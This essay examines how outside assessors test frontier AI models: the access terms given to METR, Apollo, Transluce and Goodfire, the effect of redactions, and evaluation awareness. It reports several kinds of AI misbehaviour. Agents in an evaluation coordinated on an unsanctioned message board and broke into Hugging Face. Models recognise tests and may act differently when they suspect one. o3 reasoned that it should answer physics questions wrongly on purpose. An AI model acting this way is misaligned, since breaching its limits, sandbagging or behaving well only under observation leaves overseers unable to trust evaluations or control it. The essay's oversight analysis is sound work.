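Testing a finished model may miss what happened earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Apollo says testing the final version could not have caught the problem.

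The investigation of that break-in shows how hard it is to review the records afterwards. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July. Even if all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven minutes per agent. They therefore had to rely on searches, summaries or a selection of the transcripts.

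METR states that, apart from exceptions it points out, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is useful for evidence that METR saw and couldn't publish, but it can't cover a transcript that nobody on METR's team opened.

Longer stays should help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. Syzov's Ukrainian news report (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

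Earlier terms were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic redact anything or block publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions. But if it had blocked an unfavourable review, readers might never have heard of it, so a veto can bias the published record even if every published review is honest.

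An outside assessor may be free to publish its conclusions even when readers can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR was free to give its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in December that the company could not share the unredacted report. He accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

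METR, which is independent of Anthropic, disagreed with part of the company's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR for part of this, but that is better than trusting the developer, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

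### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in November 2026. OpenAI announced them before they had reported, so it can't easily hide an unfavourable result by never mentioning the assessor. The assessors differ in how much freedom they have.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within that run. OpenAI chose the run, but it had little room to pick a flattering one because it committed to using the largest. METR can sample transcripts from training and testing, as well as records of what OpenAI's monitors flagged, so it can look for problems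 the monitors missed.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

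Transluce, the nonprofit lab that makes the log-reading program Docent, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception are any good. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms:

- Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December 2026, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
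- They can read selected evaluations and a large number of old transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.
- OpenAI has to approve the staff, and pays for computing but not for their work.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say whether its restrictions affected the conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

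Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI declined. This is valuable because readers can see where the assessors wanted to look and couldn't. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. If Apollo is right about internal use, the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models where some of the most serious risks arise.

Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public can't treat it as the same kind of check as the other three.

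OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

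The EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators a basis for access other than the developer's goodwill. It requires a developer to let qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer still picks the evaluator but has to justify its choice to the AI Office, so an official who disagrees can at least object to the stated reason.

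### When a model recognises a test

Even if a developer, a red team and an outside assessor all choose excellent tests, their results may be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested and acts differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's diesel software did something similar using a few simple signals. A language model can detect much subtler ones, such as a company whose files contain only evidence of a crime.

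The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour, but a tester who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether the model would have behaved as well without the suspicion.

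In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, only about 12 of 300 tests show how it behaves otherwise. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on its failure rate when it suspects nothing is about 25%, instead of the usual 1%. Adding more tests of the same kind lowers this bound very slowly.

A model might also try to look less capable than it is. *Log analysis* cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so it should get some wrong on purpose. Its score alone would have made it look weak at physics, but testers caught this because it wrote down its reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a transcript with no mention of a test is poor evidence that the model didn't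 suspect one.

More realistic tests should help, but it is hard to know when a test is realistic enough. Petrova and Burden had 100 people rate 100 of their 904 scenarios, with five people rating each one. The average was 4.10 out of 5 for what they call overall realism, but this includes ratings of how clear and important the scenarios were, which aren't really about realism. The scenarios scored 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt and 3.86 for how likely it was in real use. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, which are less typical.

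These ratings also measure what people find convincing, and a model may pick up on clues that people overlook. A direct check would be to ask the model to sort a mix of tests and real transcripts. If it can't do better than chance, the tests are probably realistic enough, unless it is hiding its ability to tell them apart.

Evaluation awareness affects developers, red teams and outside assessors, though not equally. A developer's test suite becomes easier for the model to recognise with repeated use, especially if descriptions of it end up in training data. Many red-team attacks are easy to recognise as attacks. Outside assessors who can read records of the model's ordinary work have an advantage because that work involved no test to recognise, although the model may still have suspected it was being watched.

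Ordinary work seldom includes the dangerous situations that assessors most want to see. Assessors can create one by taking a real transcript and changing only the last few steps, for example by adding a password the model shouldn't use. Most of the model's input is still real. For this to work, the developer has to give assessors access to its records and protect the privacy of the people in them.
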